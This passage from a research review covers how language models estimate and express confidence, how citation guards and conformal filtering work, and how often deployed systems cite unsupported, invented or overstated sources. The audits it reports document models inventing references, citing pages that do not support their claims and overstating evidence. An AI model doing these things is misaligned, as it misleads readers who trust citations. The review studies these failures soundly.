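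Liu and Wang's final training stage offers some practical evidence about confidence targets, although they don't present it that way. Each true claim earned 1 − ε points and each false one lost ε, with ε set to 0.6. Including a claim therefore raised the expected score only if its chance of being true was above 60%, the same rule as a confidence target of 0.6. This stage raised accuracy on FactBench from 82.5% to 84.4%. When ε was 1, so that even a true claim earned nothing, the model became too cautious and left out more of the facts it should have covered. Liu and Wang also tried to reward truth and calibration together, but this failed, which suggests that a sensible scoring formula doesn't guarantee that training will produce useful confidence scores.

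### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, introduced AA-Omniscience, a factual benchmark that penalizes errors. Its main index runs from −100 to 100, adding a point for a correct answer, subtracting one for a wrong answer and giving nothing for declining, which is equivalent to a confidence target of 0.5. The company also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, instead of declining, out of all those it doesn't answer correctly.

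The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 59% in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' October article, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Frequent guessing is therefore not inevitable in language models.

Each of these rates is a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly, not of all its answers. If a model answered 60% of the questions correctly and guessed wrong on 59% of the rest, about 24% of all its responses would be wrong, and its index would be 36. GPT-6.2 Astra answers the second-highest share of questions correctly, after Claude Fable 5.2, so it has fewer opportunities to guess than most models.

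A model can also get a low rate by declining to answer almost every question. The lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page is 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. The index is a better guide because it also counts correct answers. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that when the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero on the index, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13. The *All evaluations* page has since listed GPT-6 Astra at 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 43.

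## Turning scores into flags, hedges and deletions

Once each claim has a score, a system can leave a doubtful claim alone, flag it, hedge it, make it vaguer or delete it. The best choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and on whether the score estimates how well a source supports the claim or how likely the claim is to be true.

### When a flag is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that the cited source supports a claim. Let *M* be the cost of missing an unsupported claim, and *F* the cost of a false alarm, which is a flag on a supported claim. A flag does harm only if the source supports the claim, so its average cost is *p* × *F*. Leaving the claim unflagged costs (1 − *p*) × *M* on average. The flag is cheaper when

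*p* × *F* < (1 − *p*) × *M*

which rearranges to

*p* < *M* ÷ (*M* + *F*)

If a miss does four times as much harm as a false alarm, then *M* = 4, *F* = 1 and the threshold is 0.8. At a probability of 0.7, flagging does 0.7 units of harm on average and not flagging does 1.2. At 0.9, flagging does 0.9 and not flagging does 0.4. Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so a developer doesn't have to estimate the absolute size of either. A ratio of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, and a ratio of 19 gives 0.95.

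Kalai and colleagues use the same calculation in the confidence target they proposed for tests, where a target of 0.8 means that an error loses four points. The rule above also assumes that a flag prevents all the harm of an unsupported claim. If readers ignore half of the flags, a flag prevents on average only 2 of the 4 units of harm, and the threshold falls to 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67.

The rule works only if the scores are calibrated. Suppose an overconfident verifier gives 0.85 to a group of claims, but sources support only 60% of them. The rule leaves them all unflagged, for an average penalty of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 per claim, when flagging them would have reduced it to 0.6. A developer with enough labelled claims can avoid this problem by trying every threshold on them and keeping the one with the lowest total penalty, as long as the scores rank claims well. The developer must still set the two penalties,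 though, and many would find it easier to say what share of unsupported claims they are willing to miss.

### A guard that limits the share of misses

Goo and colleagues built a tool for such developers. Their guard takes each cited sentence through three steps:

1. **Check.** A verifier scores how well the cited passage supports the sentence.
2. **Move.** If the score is too low, the guard looks for a better passage among those the system already has, and the verifier checks that passage too. If it passes, the guard moves the citation there and leaves the sentence unchanged.
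3. **Flag.** Otherwise, the guard marks the sentence as unverified and keeps it for a person to review.

If a system had both the encyclopedia passage and Hurwitz's article but cited the passage for the claim about Bombay, the guard could move the citation to the article. If the system had only the passage, the guard would flag the claim.

By default, the guard finds the replacement with BM25, a standard formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the claim. In a test on questions about research papers, BM25 ranked the right passage first 69% of the time, compared with 76% for the best language model and 3% for a random choice. A passage can share words with a claim without supporting it, so the verifier has to check the replacement. Moving citations helped less on answers from real systems, because most of the truly unsupported claims had no supporting passage to cite.

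**The threshold rule.** To set the threshold, a developer collects *n* citations that people have labelled unsupported and sorts their verifier scores from lowest to highest. If α is the share of unsupported citations the developer is willing to miss, the threshold is the *k*th lowest score, where

*k* = (*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

The guard flags every citation that scores at or below the threshold. With 19 examples and a tolerance of 10%, *k* is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th lowest score is 0.61 and the 19th is 0.84, the threshold is 0.61.

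The proof starts with a new unsupported citation of the same kind as the 19 examples. Nothing distinguishes it from them in advance, so its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 20th lowest among the 20 scores. If it ranks 18th or lower, at most 17 examples score below it, so its score is no higher than the 18th lowest example's and the guard catches it. The chance of that is 18 ÷ 20, or 90%. In general, the chance is at least *k* ÷ (*n* + 1), which the rounding keeps at or above 1 − α.

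The proof holds even if the scores are uncalibrated or poor, though a poor verifier would need a higher threshold and would flag more of the sound citations. It requires at least nine unsupported examples for a 10% tolerance and at least 99 for a 1% tolerance. With only eight examples and a 10% tolerance, the threshold would be the ninth lowest of eight scores, which doesn't exist, so the guard would have to flag everything.

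**Catch rates.** Goo and colleagues calibrated the guard on QASA, a set of questions about research papers. With targets of 90%, 94% and 98%, it caught those percentages of unsupported citations in examples held out from calibration. The rounding matters most for small samples. With 25 examples and a target of 90%, the rule caught 92%, while taking the 90th percentile of the scores caught 85%. These figures are averages over many random splits of the data, so a single calibration set can give a lower catch rate.

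The proof doesn't limit false alarms, since a guard that flagged every citation would meet any target. With a 90% target, the guard flagged 3.3% of the citations in answers from OpenScholar and 6.1% of those from PaperQA2. Goo and colleagues call this a small amount of reviewing. Nobody labelled those citations, so we don't know what share of the flags were false alarms.

The low flag rates look less reassuring because the guard missed many harder examples. The unsupported citations from QASA paired a claim with a different passage from the same paper, and the verifier gave them an average score of only 0.20. In SciFact's unsupported citations, the passage is on the claim's exact topic but doesn't support it, and the average score was 0.50. The threshold that caught 90% of QASA's unsupported citations caught 37% of SciFact's. Setting the threshold on SciFact's examples brought the catch rate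 back to 90%, but the guard then flagged about 46% of the citations in the real systems' answers. If 5% of those citations were unsupported, at least 41 of every 46 flags would be false alarms. Goo and colleagues expect real errors to be harder to catch than QASA's and easier than SciFact's.

One recommendation is that developers recalibrate by labelling about 200 flagged citations from their own system. But that sample leaves out the unsupported citations that the old threshold missed because they scored too high. The sample should be random, and only its unsupported citations should count towards the 200. If 5% of citations are unsupported, finding 200 of them would take about 4,000 labels.

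The second step of the guard also weakens the bound, because the verifier may wrongly accept a replacement passage for an unsupported claim that failed the first check. If each check independently missed 10% of unsupported claims and every flagged claim had a replacement to try, 19% of unsupported claims could get through.

### Deleting claims until the rest are correct

The same threshold rule can decide which claims to delete. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) split an answer into claims, score each one, delete those below a threshold and have a model join the rest into a new text. This way of setting a threshold from labelled examples is called conformal prediction.

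In this method, each example is a whole answer instead of a single citation. For each answer, the developer finds how high the threshold must be to delete every false claim, which depends on the highest-scoring one. If an answer has true claims that score 0.9 and 0.7 and a false one that scores 0.8, the threshold has to be above 0.8, so the true claim at 0.7 is deleted too. The developer then takes the *k*th lowest of these thresholds across all the labelled answers, using the same formula for *k*.

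The guarantee is that a new answer has a probability of at least 1 − α of containing no false claims. This probability is an average over questions like the labelled ones, so it isn't guaranteed for each topic separately. With a target of 80%, one answer in five can still contain an error. The people labelling the claims decided what counted as correct, and Mohri and Hashimoto counted subjective statements as correct. An empty answer also counts as correct because it contains no claims.

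They tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three datasets, scoring each claim by how many of five other answers also contained it. For biographies, the share of answers without errors rose from under a third to about 80% when the method deleted about half the claims. For questions that people had typed into Google, deleting a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 percentage points. For mathematics problems, deleting a tenth produced a similar gain. A shortened answer can still be useful. The biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy lost his date and place of birth and his award nominations but kept his career at *The Globe and Mail*.

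Stricter targets can leave almost nothing of an answer. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) applied the method with a 95% target to answers that models wrote after searching for evidence. A claim counted as correct if the evidence supported it. The table shows the results for GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model.

| Dataset | Answers with any text left | Claims kept | Remaining answers with full support |
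|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 51% | 43% | 96% |
| HotpotQA | 36% | 24% | 95% |
| Natural Questions | 17% | 11% | 89% |

On Natural Questions, 65% of answers were fully supported before filtering and about 98% afterwards. But 83% of the filtered answers were empty, and empty answers counted as fully supported. Only about 15% of the questions got a fully supported answer that contained any text.

Two features of the experiment made the losses worse. Rehman and Yeh calibrated on just 30 answers at a time. With a 95% target, the formula picks the highest of the 30 values, so a single unsupported claim with a high score sets the threshold for every claim. They also scored claims by their similarity to the retrieved passages, which is a poor guide to whether the passages support them. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which uses related methods, concludes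 that raising a threshold can't make up for an unreliable scorer.

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that small entailment models scored claims at least as well as prompted language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation. The guarantee failed when new questions differed from the labelled ones or when misleading material was present, much as the guard's did on SciFact. To expose empty answers, the paper proposes reporting how many answers keep any text and how many still contain enough correct information to answer the question.

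### Replacing a doubtful detail with a vaguer one

Deletion removes a whole claim even when only one detail is in doubt. A model may have low confidence in the day Amelia Earhart was born but high confidence in the year. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) therefore replace doubtful claims with vaguer ones, a method they call selective abstraction.

The model writes an answer, splits it into claims and states its confidence in each. For every claim below a chosen threshold, it writes increasingly vague versions and states its confidence in those too. For Earhart, "born on July 24, 1897" might become "born in July 1897", then "born in 1897", then "born in the 1890s". The system keeps the most specific version that passes the threshold, or deletes the claim if none does. The model then combines the remaining claims into a new answer.

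A vague claim is easier to get right, so a fair test also has to measure how much information the answer loses. Goren and colleagues measure the information in a claim by how far it narrows down the possibilities:

information = 1 − log(number of things that fit the claim) ÷ log(number of things of that type)

Wikidata, a public database, lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England, so "born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" scores 0.28. Changing "born in London" to "born in England" keeps about 70% of the information, while deleting it keeps none.

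The comparison used the average share of unsupported claims at different levels of retained information. Selective abstraction lowered this average, relative to deletion, by 21% for biographies by five models and by 13% for questions on a wider range of subjects. The best result was for GPT-5.2 on biographies, from 11.6% to 7.5%. For gpt-oss-120b the average fell from 60% to 45%, which still left many errors. Much of the benefit seems to come from rewriting in general, because selective abstraction was only 7 to 8% better on average than letting the model rewrite each doubtful claim freely, without producing an ordered series.

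The method depends on the model having low confidence in the details it gets wrong, so a confident error stays in the answer unchanged. It also assumes that a vaguer version of the claim is true. Removing the invented 27% from Illingworth's summary would leave "poetry improves memory", which still misdescribes the study, which wasn't about memory.

### Hedges that match the model's confidence

A hedge keeps the detail and changes how firmly the sentence asserts it. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, measure whether the wording fits the model's own confidence. Their score for an answer is

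1 − average over claims of |decisiveness − confidence|

Decisiveness is the probability a reader would give the claim based only on its wording. Confidence is the share of 20 further answers to the same question that don't contradict the claim. The score is 1 minus the gap between the two. Suppose 16 of the 20 answers don't contradict the claim that Harrison recorded part of *Wonderwall Music* in Bombay, so confidence is 0.8. The plain sentence scores 0.8 if a reader takes it as certain. Adding "probably" raises the score to 0.95 if the reader takes the word to mean 75%.

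A high score, called "faithful", is unrelated to the faithfulness of citations and doesn't show that the claim is true. A model that repeats the same error in all 20 samples gets a perfect score for stating it without a hedge.

To compare models, Yona and colleagues average the scores so that each level of confidence counts equally. A model that never hedges then gets about 0.5. Without special instructions, GPT-4, Gemini and three other models scored between 0.52 and 0.57, because they stated everything as certain. Asking them to hedge when unsure helped only a little. The best score was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on one dataset. The models also often hedged claims they were confident about.

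*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in 16 later models, then improved the scores with better prompts. The most effective prompts describe the model as very good at judging what it knows and give examples of hedging phrases. On questions about lesser-known subjects, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.57 with a simple request to express uncertainty and 0.75 with these prompts, while Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 0.60 to about 0.73. The hedging examples alone produced at least half of the gain in all four models tested. People preferred the new answers to those from the simple request 83% of the time.

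Better estimates of truth didn't reliably lead to better hedges. Two methods meant to match confidence to accuracy lowered hedging scores from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29, while temperature scaling had mixed effects. A developer who recalibrates a model's confidence should therefore check its wording separately. A program could choose the hedge from the calibrated number instead of leaving the choice to the model.

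### Training a model to mark its own doubt

A program can act on a fixed marker more easily than on a phrase such as "I think". Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model to write a marker reading "uncertain" whenever it reached a reasoning step that might be wrong. The system can then search for evidence before the model gives its final answer.

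| Final answer | Reward without the marker | Reward with the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong | −2 | 0 |

Under these rewards, an unnecessary marker loses 1.5 points and a missing one loses 2, so marking a step gives a higher expected score when its chance of being right is below 2 ÷ (2 + 1.5), or about 57%. A developer who considers unmarked errors more harmful could raise the penalty for them, and the model should then mark more steps.

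Across six sets of factual questions, training raised the share of wrong answers that came with a marker from 38% to 59%. Accuracy rose from 18% to 29%, but some of that gain may come from formatting. Before training, the model gave its final answer in the required form only 59% of the time, and afterwards it almost always did.

In a further test, a classifier that read the model's hidden states decided which markers should trigger a search. The system then sent 88% of the wrong answers to a search, up from 15%, and 83% of the searches it triggered were for wrong answers. The baseline for that second figure is about 71%, which a model that is right 29% of the time would reach by searching for everything.

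Guo and colleagues also trained a version that outputs a confidence *p* after its answer. The reward is 2*p* − *p*² if the answer is right and −*p*² if it is wrong. If the real chance of being right is *q*, the average reward is 2*pq* − *p*², which is highest when *p* equals *q*. The expected calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and the share of wrong answers with a confidence above 0.7 fell from 89% to 4%.

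That success is surprising, because this reward differs only by a constant from the combined reward that failed for Liu and Wang. A likely reason is that about two thirds of the answers here were wrong, so the reward penalized overconfidence heavily, while most of Liu and Wang's claims were true. The marker and the stated confidence have so far worked on questions with one short answer, and neither shows which sentence of a long answer is in doubt.

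### Four treatments of the Bombay claim

Suppose the encyclopedia passage is the only source, the verifier's probability that it supports the Bombay claim is 0.02, and 80% of the model's sampled answers mention Bombay. With *M* = 4 and *F* = 1, the expected loss would be 3.92 if the claim is left unflagged and 0.02 if it is flagged.

| Treatment | What the reader sees | What happens to the information |
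|---|---|---|
| Flag | Harrison recorded part of it in Bombay. [No source found] | The reader gets the true claim and knows that it needs checking |
| Hedge | Harrison probably recorded part of it in Bombay. | The claim stays, but the reader can't tell that it has no source |
| Vaguer claim | Harrison recorded part of it in India. | The city is lost, and the passage doesn't support the new claim either |
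| Deletion | Nothing | The reader loses a true fact |

The flag suits this claim best because the problem is the missing source, and no other treatment makes that clear to the reader. It should read "no source found" rather than "doubtful", since the model has fairly good reason to think the claim is true. The model could add a hedge for the remaining 20% of doubt. Making the claim vaguer would be better if the samples agreed on India but named different cities. Deletion would make sense if the samples disagreed about the country too, or if the answer could include only claims its sources support.

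## How accurate the citations of deployed systems are

A citation for the claim that George Harrison recorded part of *Wonderwall Music* in Bombay could fail in three ways. It could name a book that doesn't exist. It could link to a real page on the wrong subject, such as a history of Bombay's railways. Or it could link to an encyclopedia passage about Harrison that doesn't mention where he recorded. A program can often detect the first failure by looking up the title in a database, but detecting the third requires reading the source. The third is by far the most common of the three in systems that can search the web.

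### Invented references in published papers

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and from PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles. They looked up each title in an index built from two academic databases, which matched 95.1% of the references. They then used a small language model to discard references to non-academic works and repair badly extracted titles, and searched Google Scholar for the rest.

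Authors misspell titles and databases miss obscure works, so a reference with no match may still be real. Zhao and colleagues therefore don't label any single reference as invented. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so they treat that earlier share as ordinary error and count only the excess as invented. If 0.5% of references had no match before 2023 and 0.9% had none later, they would estimate that 0.4% of the later references were invented.

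| Collection | Estimated share of references invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate that these collections had 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend continued to December. They consider this a lower bound, since a real title with invented authors counts as real. An invented title can also count as real if several papers already cite it. But anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would inflate the estimate. They found higher rates in papers whose wording suggests AI assistance, which supports their explanation but doesn't show that it accounts for the whole excess.

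A letter to *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz and colleagues implies a far lower rate. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), one in 2,828 papers cited a non-existent paper in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) gives the total as 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. At that ratio, there were roughly 0.3 invented references per 100 papers in 2025. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' PubMed Central sample have about 51 references each, so the rate Zhao and colleagues found is equivalent to about 14 per 100 papers, more than 40 times as high.

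The *Lancet* audit checked only references with a DOI or PubMed number, so it may have missed fabricated references that had neither. Zhao and colleagues' method would catch those, but it may also count real works as fabricated if they are missing from the databases. In both audits, the sharpest increase in fabricated references began in mid-2024, so the trend is more certain than its size.

Smaller audits show that ordinary errors are easily mistaken for invented references. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) started with 464 suspect references in computing education papers, and a cautious manual check confirmed only 30 as invented. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) withdrew its earlier finding that 17% of references in AI survey papers couldn't be resolved, because many of the apparent inventions came from errors in extracting text from PDFs.

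These audits count only the invented references that authors failed to remove, so they don't measure how often models produce them. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which 19.9 to 91.4% of model-generated references were invented, but those models are now old. Later checks also miss many invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. When journals published bioRxiv preprints that contained non-existent references, 85.3% of those references were still in the published version.

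### Newer models without a search tool

Models have improved but still invent references. In *ResearchMath-14K*, Son, Yi and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models 90 research-level mathematics problems each, without internet access. A language model extracted anything that looked like a reference from the models' reasoning, and an agent searched the web to check whether each source existed. The table compares the older and newer model in each pair.

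| Older → newer model | References per problem | Invented per problem | Share invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 → V4-Pro | 4.9 → 57.8 | 0.5 → 11.6 | 10% → 20% |
| Kimi K2 → K2.6 | 1.9 → 60.0 | 0.1 → 8.3 | 5% → 14% |
| Qwen3 30B → Qwen3.5 35B | 6.5 → 36.7 | 1.4 → 7.7 | 22% → 21% |
| Qwen3 235B → Qwen3.5 397B | 20.3 → 32.7 | 4.5 → 4.8 | 22% → 15% |

The newer models invented about five times as many references, mainly because they cited between five and six times as often. Across the four pairs combined, the share of references that were invented fell slightly, from about 19% to 17%. Son and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that developers now train models to search for and cite sources, and that the models keep citing when the search tool is missing. They also checked the models' reasoning, which many products hide or summarize, so a user might see fewer invented references than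 the table shows.

### Links to the wrong place

When a system can search, invented links are rare. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, collected 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They also sent 1,000 of the users' prompts to one model from each company. In both datasets, 1 to 2% of the cited links were invented. Some of these links came from the search results, so the check may have misclassified a few real pages as invented.

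Links were much worse in early 2025. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight search chatbots on news articles for *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, March 2025). Researchers gave each chatbot excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 publishers and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in its first three results, and graded the 1,600 answers by hand.

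More than 60% of the answers were wrong, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts. Grok 3 gave 154 citations that led to error pages. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers.

Developers have since replaced all of these models. The test was also unusual, since few people ask a chatbot to identify an excerpt, and some of the publishers blocked the chatbots' crawlers. It measured whether a chatbot could find an article, but not whether a cited article supported what the chatbot wrote about it.

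A working link can still lead to a source on the wrong subject, and a check that only confirms the source exists will miss this. *BizSage*, a 2026 paper that introduces a research agent for business studies, checked the citations in 20 literature surveys from each of several systems. It reports only five invented references for a competing agent, InternAgent-1.5, but about 40% of that agent's valid references came from unrelated fields. The comparison comes from the developer of a rival system, and InternAgent-1.5 may not have been built for business research.

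### Whether the cited page supports the claim

The most detailed comparison of all three failures is *Cited but Not Verified*, by Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026). The researchers built a research agent with web search, ran it with 14 different models and asked for reports with citations, using 130 questions from two existing benchmarks. A program extracted each sentence with its citation and fetched the cited page. It then applied three tests:

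1. **Link.** Does the page load?
2. **Relevance.** Is the page on the same topic as the sentence, according to a judge model?
3. **Support.** Does the page support the facts in the sentence, according to a judge model? A sentence fails if the page contradicts it or omits the facts, or if the judge is uncertain.

The table shows eight of the models, in order of support.

| Model | Link works | Relevant | Supported |
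|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Twelve of the 14 models had working links more than 94% of the time, but the cited pages supported the models' claims only 24 to 77% of the time. A reader who only clicks a link and glances at the page would therefore miss most of the errors. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both scored lower than their predecessors. Later versions have replaced the leading models in this test, so the figures don't describe the current ones.

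The support figures probably make citations look more misleading than they are, partly because of how the program assigns citations. It applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Suppose the four-sentence Harrison answer had one citation at the end, to a page that covers only the Bombay sessions. The program would check all four sentences against that page and fail three of them, even if the citation was meant only for the last. The method also doesn't rewrite sentences so that they make sense on their own, so the judge might have to check "He was 25 years old" without being told who "he" is.

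The judge adds more uncertainty. Onweller and colleagues calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts but don't report its error rates. A different judge could have given very different figures.

The agent's instructions also required citations and a minimum amount of searching, so its reports may differ from what the same models write in ChatGPT or Claude. Each model seems to have answered only about 30 of the 130 questions, because the share for which it produced a cited report is always a multiple of one thirtieth. All six researchers work at PricewaterhouseCoopers, a consultancy that sells advice on AI and so has a commercial interest in the subject, though it didn't build any of the models.

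These problems would hurt a model that puts one citation after a long passage more than one that cites every sentence, but otherwise they don't obviously favour one model over another. The gap between relevance and support is also too wide to dismiss. But the table doesn't show that half of GPT-5.4's citations are false.

### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls, such as searches, the agent could make before it wrote its report.

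| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, supported | Claude Opus 4.6, supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6, but at every setting at least 92% of the links worked and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues think the models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources.

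The experiment doesn't isolate that cause. An agent that searches more may also write longer reports with more detailed claims, which are harder to support, or put more sentences before each citation. The exact figures are also uncertain, because the tables don't give sample sizes and Claude's percentages at a limit of ten calls would fit a sample of just 39 citations. In the main comparison, the leading models made between 73 and 211 tool calls, yet GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, higher than at any limit above two in this experiment. The last drop, from 37.2% to 16.7%, may therefore be due to chance, but the overall decline appears in both models and is harder to explain that way.

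Facts can also change as they pass between agents. In many deep research systems, several agents read sources and send notes to an orchestrator, which writes the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces citation errors to the agent that introduced them. In the two systems with stronger models, the main problem was the orchestrator citing the wrong source, rather than the agents that read the sources making things up. In the system with smaller models, agents made things up at every stage. Changes based on this diagnosis raised citation precision by only 3 to 7 percentage points.

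### Everyday and medical answers

Most people ask chatbots short questions rather than commission long reports. Amani and colleagues split answers to such questions into claims and had a judge model check each claim against the pages the chatbot had cited and the other pages its search had returned. The citation right after the claim supported it in 30 to 46% of cases. Other citations in the same answer supported some of the rest. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14 to 53% of claims had support only in pages that the chatbot had found but not cited, so a reader couldn't trace those claims. At least 15 to 20% had no support in any of these pages.

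The claims without support were also less accurate. ChatGPT's averaged 2.84 out of 5 for factuality, compared with 3.47 for claims that the nearest citation supported. People agreed with the judge's verdicts on support 93% of the time, but a different judge assessed each company's answers, so the figures are a poor guide to which chatbot is best. The models tested directly, such as GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, have since been replaced.

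Petrova found that one claim in nine in Google's search summaries was unsupported, a much better result than any of these. Those summaries are short, which gives a model less opportunity to go beyond its sources, but the studies' methods also differ.

Some answers have no citations to check because the model did not search. Given the same 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3 ran a search for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, found no citations in 14.5% of answers from ChatGPT and 49.7% of answers from GPT-5.4 mini, which the researchers used through OpenAI's developer interface. An audit that uses only the developer interface can therefore give misleading results about the product most people use.

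The best-known audit of medical answers is SourceCheckup, published in 2025. According to Eswaran and colleagues' summary, it found that 50 to 90% of citations in long answers were not fully supported by their sources, and human annotators confirmed the verdicts. The range probably refers to whole answers, not single citations. As with Luo and colleagues' investment memos, a low error rate per claim can still leave a large share of answers with at least one error. The audited models are also out of date, and the range shouldn't be compared with Onweller and colleagues' figures for individual sentences.

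### Claims stronger than their evidence

The most recent audit, *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, October 2026), covers models released since the summer. It examines a subtler failure, in which the sources support part of a conclusion but the report states it too strongly. One report stated that a method of training models across institutions "fundamentally resolves" the problem of uneven data while strictly preserving privacy. Its sources showed that the method reduces both the data problem and the privacy problem without eliminating either.

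For each main conclusion in a report, one agent searched all the cited documents for evidence that supports it, and another searched them for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A judge model then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful to the evidence) to 5 (misleading). The table gives the range across four sets of research questions for five of the seven systems.

| System | Materially overstated (3 or more) | Severely overstated (4 or more) |
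|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 3–8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is still current, but newer versions have replaced GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, and the audit doesn't cover GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The rates may also be too high, because when two people scored 73 of the conclusions, one of them agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more. The two gave the same score 58% of the time, so how much a conclusion overstates its evidence is partly a matter of opinion.

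One likely cause is that the models read little of their sources. On one set of questions, GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the other pages, Luna relied on search extracts with a median length of 585 characters, which can easily omit the limits of a finding.

Singha Roy and colleagues then had both models write the reports again with the full text of the cited documents, with instructions to match each claim to the strength of its evidence, or with both. The full text alone reduced the share of materially overstated conclusions from 29% to 23% for Luna and from 61% to 51% for Sonnet. The instructions alone reduced it to 26% for Luna and 44% for Sonnet. Together they reduced it to 12% and 25% and made the reports longer, so the models hadn't improved their scores by writing less.

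## What readers do with citations and uncertainty flags

Readers can catch unsupported or overstated claims by opening the cited page, but few do. Many trust or doubt an answer just because it has a citation or flag. People can prefer a way of displaying citations or flags that doesn't make their judgements more accurate, so asking which one they like doesn't show whether it helps them. The most useful experiments give people a mix of right and wrong answers and count how many of each they accept.

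### How often people open a source

The best figures on everyday behaviour concern Google's search summaries. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tracked the browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. About 18% of their searches produced a summary. They clicked a source cited in the summary on about 1% of visits to pages with one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to those pages, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

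The 1% figure may be a little low because the researchers counted only the first three sources in each summary and only the next page a person visited. They also collected the summaries in April, and some may have changed by then. But the figure would have to be many times higher for checking to count as routine.

People click more when their task is to judge accuracy, though still not often. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to assess answers from nine chatbots but didn't mention the references to them. The students used ChatGPT's references most, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Their average satisfaction was above 4 out of 5 for most of the chatbots.

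### Citations and trust

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether citations raise trust even when they are irrelevant. In the study, 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Answers had zero, one or five citations, and some people got links taken at random from other participants' questions. Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five.

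In the paper's regression, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Random citations raised it by only 0.13 points, an increase that could easily be due to chance, although according to the abstract they raised trust too. People hovered over links to see their addresses for 9.8% of the answers with citations. When they checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations.

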